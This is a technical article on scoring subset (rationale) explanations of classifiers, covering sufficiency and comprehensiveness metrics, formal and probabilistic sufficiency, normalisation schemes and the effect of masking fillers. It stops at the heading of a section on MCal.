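# Trade-offs between sufficiency, calibration and sparsity in selecting model explanations

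## Explaining a prediction with part of its input

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a loan application "approve" or "deny". Many classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence. The network computes these probabilities through millions or billions of arithmetic operations that don't show why it labelled a particular review "positive", so explaining the prediction requires another method.

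A common way to explain a model's prediction is to mark part of the input and offer it as the reason. The marked part might be a few words of a text, some pixels of an image or some columns of a table row. Such a part is a subset explanation, also called a rationale, a highlight or a sufficient reason in the literature.

The law sometimes requires such explanations. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among groups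 of related features. It then names the groups with the largest shares, so the applicant sees only a short list even though the model used everything on the form.

### Scoring a part against the whole

Let x be the full input, n the number of features in it (words, pixels, columns) and S the subset. p(x) is the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full input, and p(S) is its probability for that same class when it receives only S. For example, if the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.80 for a review and 0.30 for a three-word extract from it, then p(S) is 0.30, even though the model would classify the extract as "negative".

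Sufficiency is the degree to which S alone leads the model to the same prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. It measures sufficiency by the sufficiency gap, p(x) − p(S), where lower is better. It also measures comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability falls when S is removed and the rest of the input is kept. A subset can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, if a reviewer praises a film twice in different words, either phrase alone may be sufficient, but deleting only one may barely change the probability.

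Both tests need a removal rule, which specifies what replaces the features outside S. Words can be deleted from a text, but an image needs a value for every pixel and a loan model needs a number in every column. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the options into fixed baseline values (such as a mask token), values sampled from some distribution, and a worst case in which the prediction has to stay the same under any replacement within a set range. These give different formal kinds of sufficiency, and a subset that passes under one can fail under another. So p(S) depends on both the subset and how the model responds to the replacement values, and a photograph that is nine-tenths black may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

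Highlighting parts of the input can fail to show how the model related them, whatever the explanation's score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. Highlighting "Rodney", "California" and "USA" does not show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim to "Rodney" in the evidence, though its verdict may have depended on that match.

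### Explaining a finished model, or building one that selects first

Subset explanations come from two set-ups. In the first, called post-hoc explanation, the method looks for a subset of the input to an already trained classifier, without altering the classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the word and 0 replaces it with the padding symbol that normally fills out short texts. They then adjust all the values by gradient descent so that the kept text scores high for the class, the discarded text scores low, and the mask stays small and falls in connected stretches. They prefer connected stretches because the word "good" means something else after "not", and even where there is no "not", a reader needs the neighbouring words to confirm its absence.

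In the second set-up, the model itself selects part of the input before it predicts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) writes such a model as m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x). The selector m_s takes the whole input and outputs a mask of ones and zeros, ⊙ applies the mask to the input, and the predictor m_p receives only what is left. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the training of the original 2016 design, in which the predictor learns to give the correct label from the selected words while the selector learns to pick words that help the predictor do so.

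The advantage of the second arrangement is that the predictor cannot have used words outside the highlighted text, because it never received them. This guarantee does not cover the selector, which did receive them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the selector can determine the answer from one phrase and then pass on a different phrase that it has learned will produce the same answer. The highlighted text is then all that the predictor received, but the reader still does not know which words determined the answer.

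Some designs fall in between. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a single network to output both a prediction from the full input and a subset of that input meant to be sufficient for the prediction. During training, they feed the subset back through the network to check that the prediction stays the same.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about what the model used, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

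Better decisions by users are evidence that explanations are useful, not that they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since a summary leaves things out by definition, and they call for a measure of how faithful an explanation is.

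In practice, the explanations that agree best with human annotators are not always the ones with the highest comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words, including attention, the weights by which a network combines information from different words, and LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), so the words it ranked highly mattered more to the model. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, while attention was closer to the human marking on five. Sun later found a similar trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotators in explanations that link pairs of phrases, although these explanations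 did best on most of the properties tested.

A plausible explanation can do harm when the model is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write for their own answers, cites two 2026 studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong. These free-text explanations have more room to persuade than a few highlighted words, so the effect may not be the same size for highlights.

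Even with plausibility set aside, "faithful" is ambiguous. A subset of features, presented alone, could mean "the prediction depends on these features" or "these features are enough for the prediction", as Shanklin and colleagues observe. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading and sufficiency the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they treat the choice between them as dependent on how the explanation will be used. That seems right, though anyone who publishes a score then needs to say which claim it tests.

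### Why sufficiency needs company

Sufficiency alone cannot determine which subset to choose, because the full input is always sufficient. When S equals x, the prediction is unchanged and the sufficiency gap is zero, so a method that optimized only for sufficiency could return the entire review as its explanation. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* that larger subsets are also generally more likely to be sufficient.

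*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevailing consensus that smaller subsets are more informative. This preference for small subsets rests on an assumption about readers, not about the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort needed to understand an explanation, but reports that nearly all the formulas for it in the literature measure size in some way. Size is easy to count, but it doesn't determine whether five scattered words are easier to understand than one whole sentence.

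Once size counts, a method needs some rate of exchange between brevity and everything else. A combined score makes that explicit:

J(S) = p(S) − β·|p(x) − p(S)| − λ·|S|/n

A method would compute J for each candidate and pick the one with the highest value. The term p(S) rewards sufficiency, since p(x) is fixed for a given input and raising p(S) is therefore the same as lowering the sufficiency gap. The next term, for confidence matching, uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so it penalizes a subset whether the model is less sure or more sure than it was on the full input. The last term penalizes size, measured as a share of the input. The weights β and λ, both zero or larger, set how much confidence matching and sparsity count. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, which makes the weights fairly easy to compare. Where stability matters, one can subtract a further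 term, γ·D(S), where D(S) measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

J is meant for teaching, and published methods differ from it in important ways. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) is the closest in spirit. It minimises a weighted sum of losses for faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and complexity, and lets the user set the weights. But its explanations score every feature instead of picking a subset. Bassan, Eliav and Gur pick subsets, and their training loss also has weighted terms for sufficiency and size. However, their sufficiency term is lowest when p(S) reaches 1, whatever p(x) was, so it does not penalise an overconfident subset.

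Confidence matching has a precedent in *UNIREX* (2021), a framework for training models to extract rationales, which lists an absolute difference as one possible sufficiency loss beside the one-sided kind. The stated assumption is that a part of the input should not give better task performance than the whole. (UNIREX compares losses on the correct label there, where J compares probabilities for the predicted one.)

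Other methods avoid weights. *What made you do this?* (2018) accepts a subset once the model's output on it reaches a set threshold, and gives no credit for going higher. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) fixes the size in advance, keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn, and averages the sufficiency results. The choice of threshold or percentages still determines how sufficiency is traded against sparsity.

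### A four-word review

The following example and its numbers are invented. Given the review "superb acting, slow ending", a classifier predicts "positive" with p(x) = 0.80. There are five candidate explanations. The last column gives J for β = 2 and λ = 0.1, which are arbitrary choices.

| Candidate S | Share of words kept | p(S) | Sufficiency gap | J(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.100 |
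| {superb} | 0.25 | 0.97 | −0.17 | 0.605 |
| {superb, slow} | 0.50 | 0.81 | −0.01 | 0.740 |
| {superb, acting, slow} | 0.75 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.705 |
| all four words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.700 |

For {superb}, the calculation is 0.97 − 2 × 0.17 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.605.

The model is undecided when given no words. Every other candidate keeps the prediction "positive", so a test based only on the predicted class cannot distinguish between them, and a preference for shorter explanations then selects {superb}. The sufficiency gap also favours {superb} by a wide margin, since the gap is negative, meaning the model is more confident on that one word than on the whole review. Most readers would find this explanation convincing because they expect a review containing "superb" to be positive.

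The subset {superb} omits "slow", the word that lowered the model's confidence. Adding "slow" reduces the probability from 0.97 to 0.81, almost the same as the 0.80 for the full review. Someone shown only "superb" would not know that a negative word had affected the prediction, and might wonder why the model's confidence was not higher. The two-word subset accounts for the 0.80 much better, and it scores better on J at this setting. With β at zero, {superb} would again score better.

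{superb} is still a good explanation of why the prediction is positive, but a poor one of why it is only 80% positive. {superb, slow} is also flawed, because a subset doesn't show whether each word made the prediction more or less positive. A reader who takes both words as reasons for "positive" will be puzzled by "slow", or will wrongly conclude that it makes the model's predictions more positive.

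Negative gaps also occur in real models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average sufficiency gap of −0.154 for the words LIME ranked highest. Their classifier was weak on that task, but on average it was much more confident in its answer after they removed at least half of the text.

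## How sufficiency is defined and scored

The BoolQ figure of −0.154 is an average over subsets of several sizes. LIME scores every word but does not choose a subset, so DeYoung and colleagues had to decide how many of the top-scoring words to keep. Definitions of sufficiency also differ on what replaces the removed words, and on whether only the model's predicted label must stay the same or its confidence too.

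### The ERASER scores

ERASER scores a subset by its sufficiency gap, p(x) − p(S), and by its comprehensiveness. With x∖S for the input without S,

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖S)

A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly supported its prediction.

For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues cut the ranking in one of two ways. They keep as many words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or they keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results:

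AOPC sufficiency = average over k of [p(x) − p(S_k)]

Here S_k is the top k per cent of the words. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", a term from work on images. The score is roughly the area between the curve of p(S_k) against k and a flat line at p(x). Comprehensiveness is averaged in a similar way.

Averaging over cut-offs avoids having to defend a single one, but a fixed percentage selects fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) from a short text than from a long one. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, average 16 tokens, so even 5% is less than one token. This probably explains some of the difference between LIME's average gap on film reviews (0.093) and on e-SNLI (0.389).

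DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, which provide a baseline for judging the other scores. On film reviews, random words had a gap of 0.330, far worse than any of the real methods. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, attention scored 0.122, the same as random words, and on e-SNLI it did worse than random (0.583 against 0.487).

Researchers still use these scores for language models, with adjustments. Sun computes them on the logarithm of the probability and keeps the top one to five tokens in short texts, or the top 1% to 5% in long ones. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, because both halve the probability. On ERASER's scale, the larger fall counts 45 times as much. Two papers can therefore both report "AOPC sufficiency" with scores that aren't comparable.

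*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, argues for reading sufficiency and comprehensiveness together. When a model explains a non-English input in English, the evidence it cites can score high on sufficiency but low on comprehensiveness, meaning the model could have reached the same label from other parts of the input. The study treats this pattern as a sign of neat summaries that don't reflect what the model relied on. Repetition in the input could also cause it, as when a reviewer praises a film twice.

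### Sufficiency as a guarantee

The sufficiency gap tests a subset under one removal rule. Logical sufficiency asks for much more: the prediction must survive every possible change to the other features. Let f(x) be the predicted class, and let (x_S; z_rest) be an input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from some other input z. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the condition as

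f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) illustrates logical sufficiency with a classifier that has four yes/no features. It outputs "yes" when three conditions hold: x₁ or not-x₃, x₂ or not-x₁, and x₄ or x₃. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the features x₁, x₂ and x₄ are logically sufficient. Each makes a different condition true, so the output is "yes" whatever the value of x₃.

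This guarantee has no exceptions, and it still holds when features are added to a sufficient subset. But sufficient subsets can be larger as a result. "Every possible z" includes combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of employment, and a subset may need extra features just to rule them out.

Probabilistic sufficiency relaxes the condition. The prediction has to hold with probability at least δ when the features outside S are drawn at random:

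Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ

Setting δ to 1 gives the logical version. Setting it slightly lower can make the explanation much smaller, as Subercaseaux and colleagues show with a linear model. The model has 1,000 features, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when their weighted sum is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. For an input of all ones, a logically sufficient subset needs 251 features: the first one and any 250 others. But if the other 999 features are set by fair coin flips, about 500 of them will be 1, so fixing the first feature alone preserves the prediction with probability above 0.999999.

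The result depends heavily on filling in the other features by coin flip. If each of them equals 1 only a fifth of the time, they add up to about 200 on average, well short of the required 250, and the same one-feature explanation almost always fails. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a bank customer who is told that 95% of applicants who share a few listed features would also be rejected. That claim is correct only if the distribution used to fill in the other features matches the bank's real applicants.

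*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) measures how much this matters. It calls the probability in the formula above the same-decision probability and estimates it by sampling from a trained model of the data. The paper tests several methods, including Anchors, which searches for subsets that keep the prediction the same in a required share of cases but estimates that share from its own local perturbations. With a target of 0.95 on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, Anchors returned subsets that averaged 0.66 under the trained data model. On Adult, a table of personal data with far fewer features, it reached 0.98. The 0.66 also depends on a learned distribution, so it shows a disagreement between two estimates of what inputs look like, though the one fitted to real data is more credible.

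The Adult experiment also shows on real data that guaranteeing a decision takes more features than making it highly probable. Logically sufficient subsets contained 39% of the 11 features on average, while two features (18%) were enough for an average same-decision probability of 0.95. The standard deviation across predictions was 0.08, so many individual explanations fell below 0.95.

Adding a true fact about the input can lower an explanation's probabilistic sufficiency. Another small model from Subercaseaux and colleagues has five yes/no features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and outputs "yes" when the weighted sum is at least 5. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), with missing features filled in by coin flips, the first and third features together preserve the prediction with probability 7/8. Adding the fifth lowers this to 3/4, and then adding the second lowers it to 1/2, because both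 values count against "yes". Adding the fourth raises it to 1. Someone who tests only whether one more feature helps could easily stop at the wrong set of features.

The two kinds of guarantee also differ in how hard they are to check. A program can check logical sufficiency for a decision tree in time proportional to the tree's size, according to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022). *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) covers models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. When each feature has only a few possible values, checking logical sufficiency in these models is fast, but computing the exact share of completions that keep the prediction is as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic formula. Estimating the share takes much less computation. By a standard bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues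 use, about 18,400 random completions give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value 95% of the time, however many features there are. Sampling cannot establish logical sufficiency, though, because a single exception refutes it and the sample could miss that exception.

### Keeping the label, the confidence or the whole distribution

The same-decision probability measures how often the label stays the same across random completions of the missing features, but not how confident the model is. Wang and colleagues compare it with the expected prediction, which is the model's average probability over the same completions. When the removal rule samples the missing features and averages the outputs, p(S) is the expected prediction.

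Same-decision probability and expected prediction can rank subsets in opposite orders. In an invented example, a model outputs "positive" when its probability is above 0.5. With subset A, every completion gives a probability of 0.51. With subset B, 90% of completions give 0.99 and the rest give 0.40. The same-decision probability is 1 for A and 0.90 for B, but the expected prediction is 0.51 for A and 0.931 for B. If the full input had a probability of 0.95, most people would prefer B. Wang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where doctors care more about the probability of cancer than about a yes-or-no answer.

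They choose to maximise the expected prediction, partly because it is easier to compute for some models, and they prove that it also gives a minimum for the other measure:

same-decision probability > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T)

T is the threshold and U is any upper limit on the model's output once S is fixed. With U = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.862 for subset B, close to the true value of 0.90, but only 0.02 for subset A, where the true value is 1. A high expected prediction is therefore good evidence that the label is stable, but a low one is weak evidence either way.

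Neither measure accounts for the classes the model did not choose. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which ERASER followed for its pair of criteria, defined sufficiency more strictly, requiring the probabilities of all the classes given S to equal those given x. ERASER compares only the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, an exact match satisfies both definitions, because one probability determines the other. With three or more, a subset can match the probability of the predicted class while the other probabilities differ greatly. An image model might give "cat" 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and "fox" 0.10 on the full picture, but 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 on the subset. The sufficiency gap is zero, but the second most likely class has changed from "dog" to "fox".

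The usual way to score the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over classes y of p(y | x) · log[p(y | x) / p(y | S)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the cat picture, it is about 0.41 with natural logarithms. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts many explanation methods into one framework and separates those that track the probability of a chosen class from those that use this kind of divergence.

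KL divergence also penalises overconfidence, even with two classes. For the four-word review, the overconfident subset {superb} has a KL divergence of 0.225, compared with about 0.0003 for {superb, slow}. A simpler fix is to use the absolute difference, as in confidence matching. PGU, one of the eight faithfulness scores that Shanklin and colleagues compare, takes this difference after changing the features outside the top-ranked set.

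Several methods use the distribution-preserving version of sufficiency as a training objective. *Learning to Explain* (2018) fixes the number of features and selects those that carry the most information about the model's output. *Hide&Seek* (2026) minimises the KL divergence plus a weighted penalty for the size of the selected feature set. Both objectives are averages over many inputs, so a good average score does not guarantee a good match on any particular input. Because the true p(y | S) is unknown, *Hide&Seek* also has to estimate it with a trained model, and the accuracy of the score depends on that estimate.

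### When an empty explanation scores well

Some classifiers predict one class with high confidence even when they receive no input, so almost any subset of the input looks sufficient for that class. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this problem with a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks. The annotators highlighted nothing in comments without an attack, and the model predicted "no attack" for an empty text. One such comment therefore scored 0.971 for sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its comprehensiveness was 0 because there were no highlighted words to remove.

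Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each subset with the empty input, ∅. They first set negative gaps to zero, so that a subset gets no credit for making the model more confident than it was. Their normalised score then simplifies to

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(S)) / max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

and they clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. The denominator, which they call the null difference, is the confidence the model loses when it loses everything. The score is the share of that loss that S prevents. If p(x) is 0.80 and p(∅) is 0.50, a subset with p(S) = 0.65 scores 0.5. If p(∅) is already 0.75, a subset with p(S) = 0.76 scores just 0.2, although its raw gap of 0.04 looks excellent. They normalise comprehensiveness by dividing it by the null difference.

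With this correction, the highlights for "no attack" comments were barely more informative than an empty text, as expected. However, when the model's default is very strong, the null difference is close to zero, and dividing by it makes tiny changes in probability look large. If the model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the full one, the score is undefined. These cases motivated the correction, so it seems wise to report the null difference next to the score. Because of clipping, {superb} and {superb, slow} both score a perfect 1, so the normalised score does not distinguish an overconfident subset from a well-matched one.

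Raw sufficiency also depends on properties of the model that have little to do with the explanation. Carton and colleagues scored the same human highlights with several classifiers. In five of six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or a random forest. The scores could also keep changing during training after accuracy had levelled off.

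### The attainable range differs by model

Comparing with the empty input fixes one end of the scale. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that both the best and the worst attainable scores vary from model to model. Its simplest example uses two linear models with four yes/no features. One has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when every feature is 1, and because the models are linear, the exact contribution of each feature is known. The sufficiency score is averaged over every subset size, from three features to none, and lower is better. Even with perfectly correct rankings, the first model scores 0.50 and the second 0.35, only because the second concentrates its weight on one feature.

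Interactions between features shift the range too. Edin and colleagues tested a model whose output gains 0.7 if either feature in the first pair is present and 0.3 if either in the second is, and another that requires both features in each pair. The average drop in output as features are removed ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model, so the ranges don't overlap. In the "either" model, no ranking gets the best score on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ranking both features of the 0.7 pair first gives the best comprehensiveness, because removing only one has no effect. Ranking one feature from each pair first gives the best sufficiency, because a second from the same pair adds nothing.

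Their solution is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could get, for that model and that input, and to rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The experiments covered twelve language models, built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight methods of ranking words and five datasets. On Yelp reviews short enough to try every possible ranking, the highest attainable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and about 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

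They then checked whether normalising the scores changes the ranking. The table gives the rank correlation between raw and normalised scores, where 1 means an identical order.

| Dataset | Models, sufficiency | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
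| SNLI | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| AG-News | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Normalising mostly preserves the ranking of explanation methods, so raw scores are reasonably safe for comparing methods on one model. They are much less safe for comparing models, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had used them this way. Those studies' findings may still be right, but the raw scores are not good evidence for them.

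The rescaling takes a lot of computation. Trying every ordering is possible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer ones. On a data-centre GPU, this took about a minute for a 100-word input and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Tracking five candidate orderings at a time was enough for most datasets, but AG-News required 1,000.

### Does a sufficient subset help a model learn?

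Early results suggested that a low sufficiency gap is only weakly related to whether pointing a model to the subset improves it, even though a low gap might indicate that the subset contains the information that matters for the task. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the sentences that people had marked in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85 and accuracy rose. On the film-review snippets of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, sufficiency was almost identical but accuracy fell.

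In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) expected words with a low sufficiency gap to be easier to identify and more useful in training. To test this, they measured the gap for human-marked words in six datasets, using four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They then trained each model with an extra penalty whenever its attention departed from the human marking, and checked whether it classified new texts better. In a separate test, they trained models to predict which words people had marked.

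The results supported neither expectation. The extra training improved average performance in only 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest improvement was a 14% rise in BERT's performance on recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics. For BERT, the correlation between gap and improvement across datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant with six data points (p = 0.33). The gap did not correlate with how easily a model could identify the marked words.

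For individual texts, the pattern was sometimes reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the largest gaps and the 10% with the smallest. On the task where the extra training had helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the large-gap texts, and GPT-Neo's was 75 points higher. The difference was 9 points for Pythia and 1 point for ModernBERT. They conclude that the gap measures how much the surrounding words affect the prediction, not how informative the marked words are, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

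That pattern may partly result from how the gap is computed. In their worked example, Kamp and colleagues compute it on the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. If they did so throughout, p(x) would be low for texts the model gets wrong, which limits how positive the gap can be but still allows it to be very negative. Texts with large positive gaps would then tend to be ones the model gets right, whatever the marked words contain. The new name still fits, because p(x) − p(S) is by definition the effect of adding everything outside S.

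## How replacing the removed features affects the score

The sufficiency gap depends on what replaces the features outside S. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when filler replaces them, the drop may come from the missing evidence or from the filler itself. The gap combines both effects in one number.

### Choosing the filler

A removal rule can use fixed filler or sample it, and *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two ways of sampling. With z for the sampled values, they are:

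- marginal: p(S) = average of p(x_S; z_rest), with z_rest drawn without regard to x_S
- conditional: the same average, with z_rest drawn from inputs that share x_S

Suppose a hospital's table has columns for sex and pregnancy, and S contains only "pregnant". Marginal replacement will make some of the pregnant patients male, a combination absent from the training data. Conditional replacement will always fill in "female", which is realistic, but if the model uses only the sex column, {pregnant} will look sufficient even though the model doesn't use the pregnancy column. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

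*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the way removed features are replaced affects the result even in a linear model. In an invented example, a model outputs 5a + c, with a = 0.1 and c = 2. Setting a to zero changes the output by 0.5 and setting c to zero changes it by 2, so c matters more. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added to each feature instead, the average changes are 2.5 for a and 0.5 for c, so a matters more. The best explanation method multiplies each weight by the feature's value when features are set to zero, but uses the weight alone when noise is added.

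Picard and colleagues also tried eleven fillers on image classifiers, using two scores. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first, and its ranking of explanation methods changed greatly with the filler. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the most important pixels first, so it is closer to sufficiency than Deletion is. Its rankings varied less with the filler, but about 80% of the score came from images that were out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Picard and colleagues think the rankings varied less because Insertion favors the pixels that most quickly make the image look normal again.

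Any method that favours short explanations also favours the inputs on which p(S) is hardest to interpret, because the model receives more filler when S is smaller.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal made an early case against out-of-distribution inputs in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Previous critics had said that when such inputs lower a model's confidence, it is unclear whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the input. Hase and colleagues find that argument too weak, because for a particular trained model it is clear that changing the features changed the prediction.

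Hase and colleagues object that a model's response to replaced features may not reflect what it learned from data. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains it by replacing each word with a mask token. The mask token never appears in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Every explanation of that model uses this arbitrary output. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and Hase and colleagues call an explanation that conveys something else "socially misaligned".

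One study compared five removal rules on BERT and RoBERTa by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring the loss of accuracy. Hiding words from the model's attention and replacing them with a mask token reduced accuracy least. Replacing them with a vector of zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token, and deleting them also did worse in several comparisons. The fifth rule averages the model's output over plausible words suggested by a language model. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule and took over ten times as long, although it sounds the most realistic. Loss of accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the altered text is to the model, since a plausible new word can also supply misleading evidence.

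One remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal rules, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The explanation scores often got worse. When Hase and colleagues drew random subsets and kept the best, the sufficiency gap on SNLI rose from −1.54 to 15.38 percentage points, and comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.78 to 31.62. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs can easily make an ordinary model nearly certain, so a search easily finds subsets that score well. This is a good reason to distrust some of the excellent scores in the literature, though the sufficiency gap changed much less on the other datasets.

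### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in image models. They blacked out small square patches of photographs and tested them on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

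*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports a related oddity. Blacking out random patches of an image hurt accuracy more than blacking out the most important patches first. Accuracy averaged over all amounts of masking was 0.181 for random patches and 0.340 for important ones. Important patches tend to form one block, whereas random patches leave scattered black squares that resemble a crossword.

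The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight filler colours, and for ResNet-50 the top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. They then removed the top-ranked regions and measured how quickly the prediction changed. Random explanations did about as well as the model's own, so the test could not distinguish between them.

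*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" and still does so when it receives only some of the relevant patches. Blacking out irrelevant patches instead flips the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the shift towards "healthy" persisted even when the masking avoided the central area, where tumours are most likely. A subset that shows the tumour and little else could therefore get a poor sufficiency score because of the black area around it.

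To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full inputs. Let q_masked(y) and q_full(y) be the shares of inputs that the model assigns to class y:

missingness bias = sum over classes y of q_masked(y) · log[q_masked(y) / q_full(y)]

The bias is a KL divergence between the model's class frequencies on full inputs and on masked inputs, not between its two outputs for one input. If a model labels half of full scans "tumor" but only a quarter of masked ones, the bias is about 0.13 with natural logarithms.

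The formula can miss changes in the model's predictions. If masking changes equal numbers of predictions from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor", the frequencies stay the same and the bias is zero. The formula can also give a positive bias when the model predicts sensibly. If the model classifies 60% of full scans as "healthy", it should predict "healthy" for every fully masked scan, but the formula then gives a bias of 0.51.

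### Correcting the outputs with MCal

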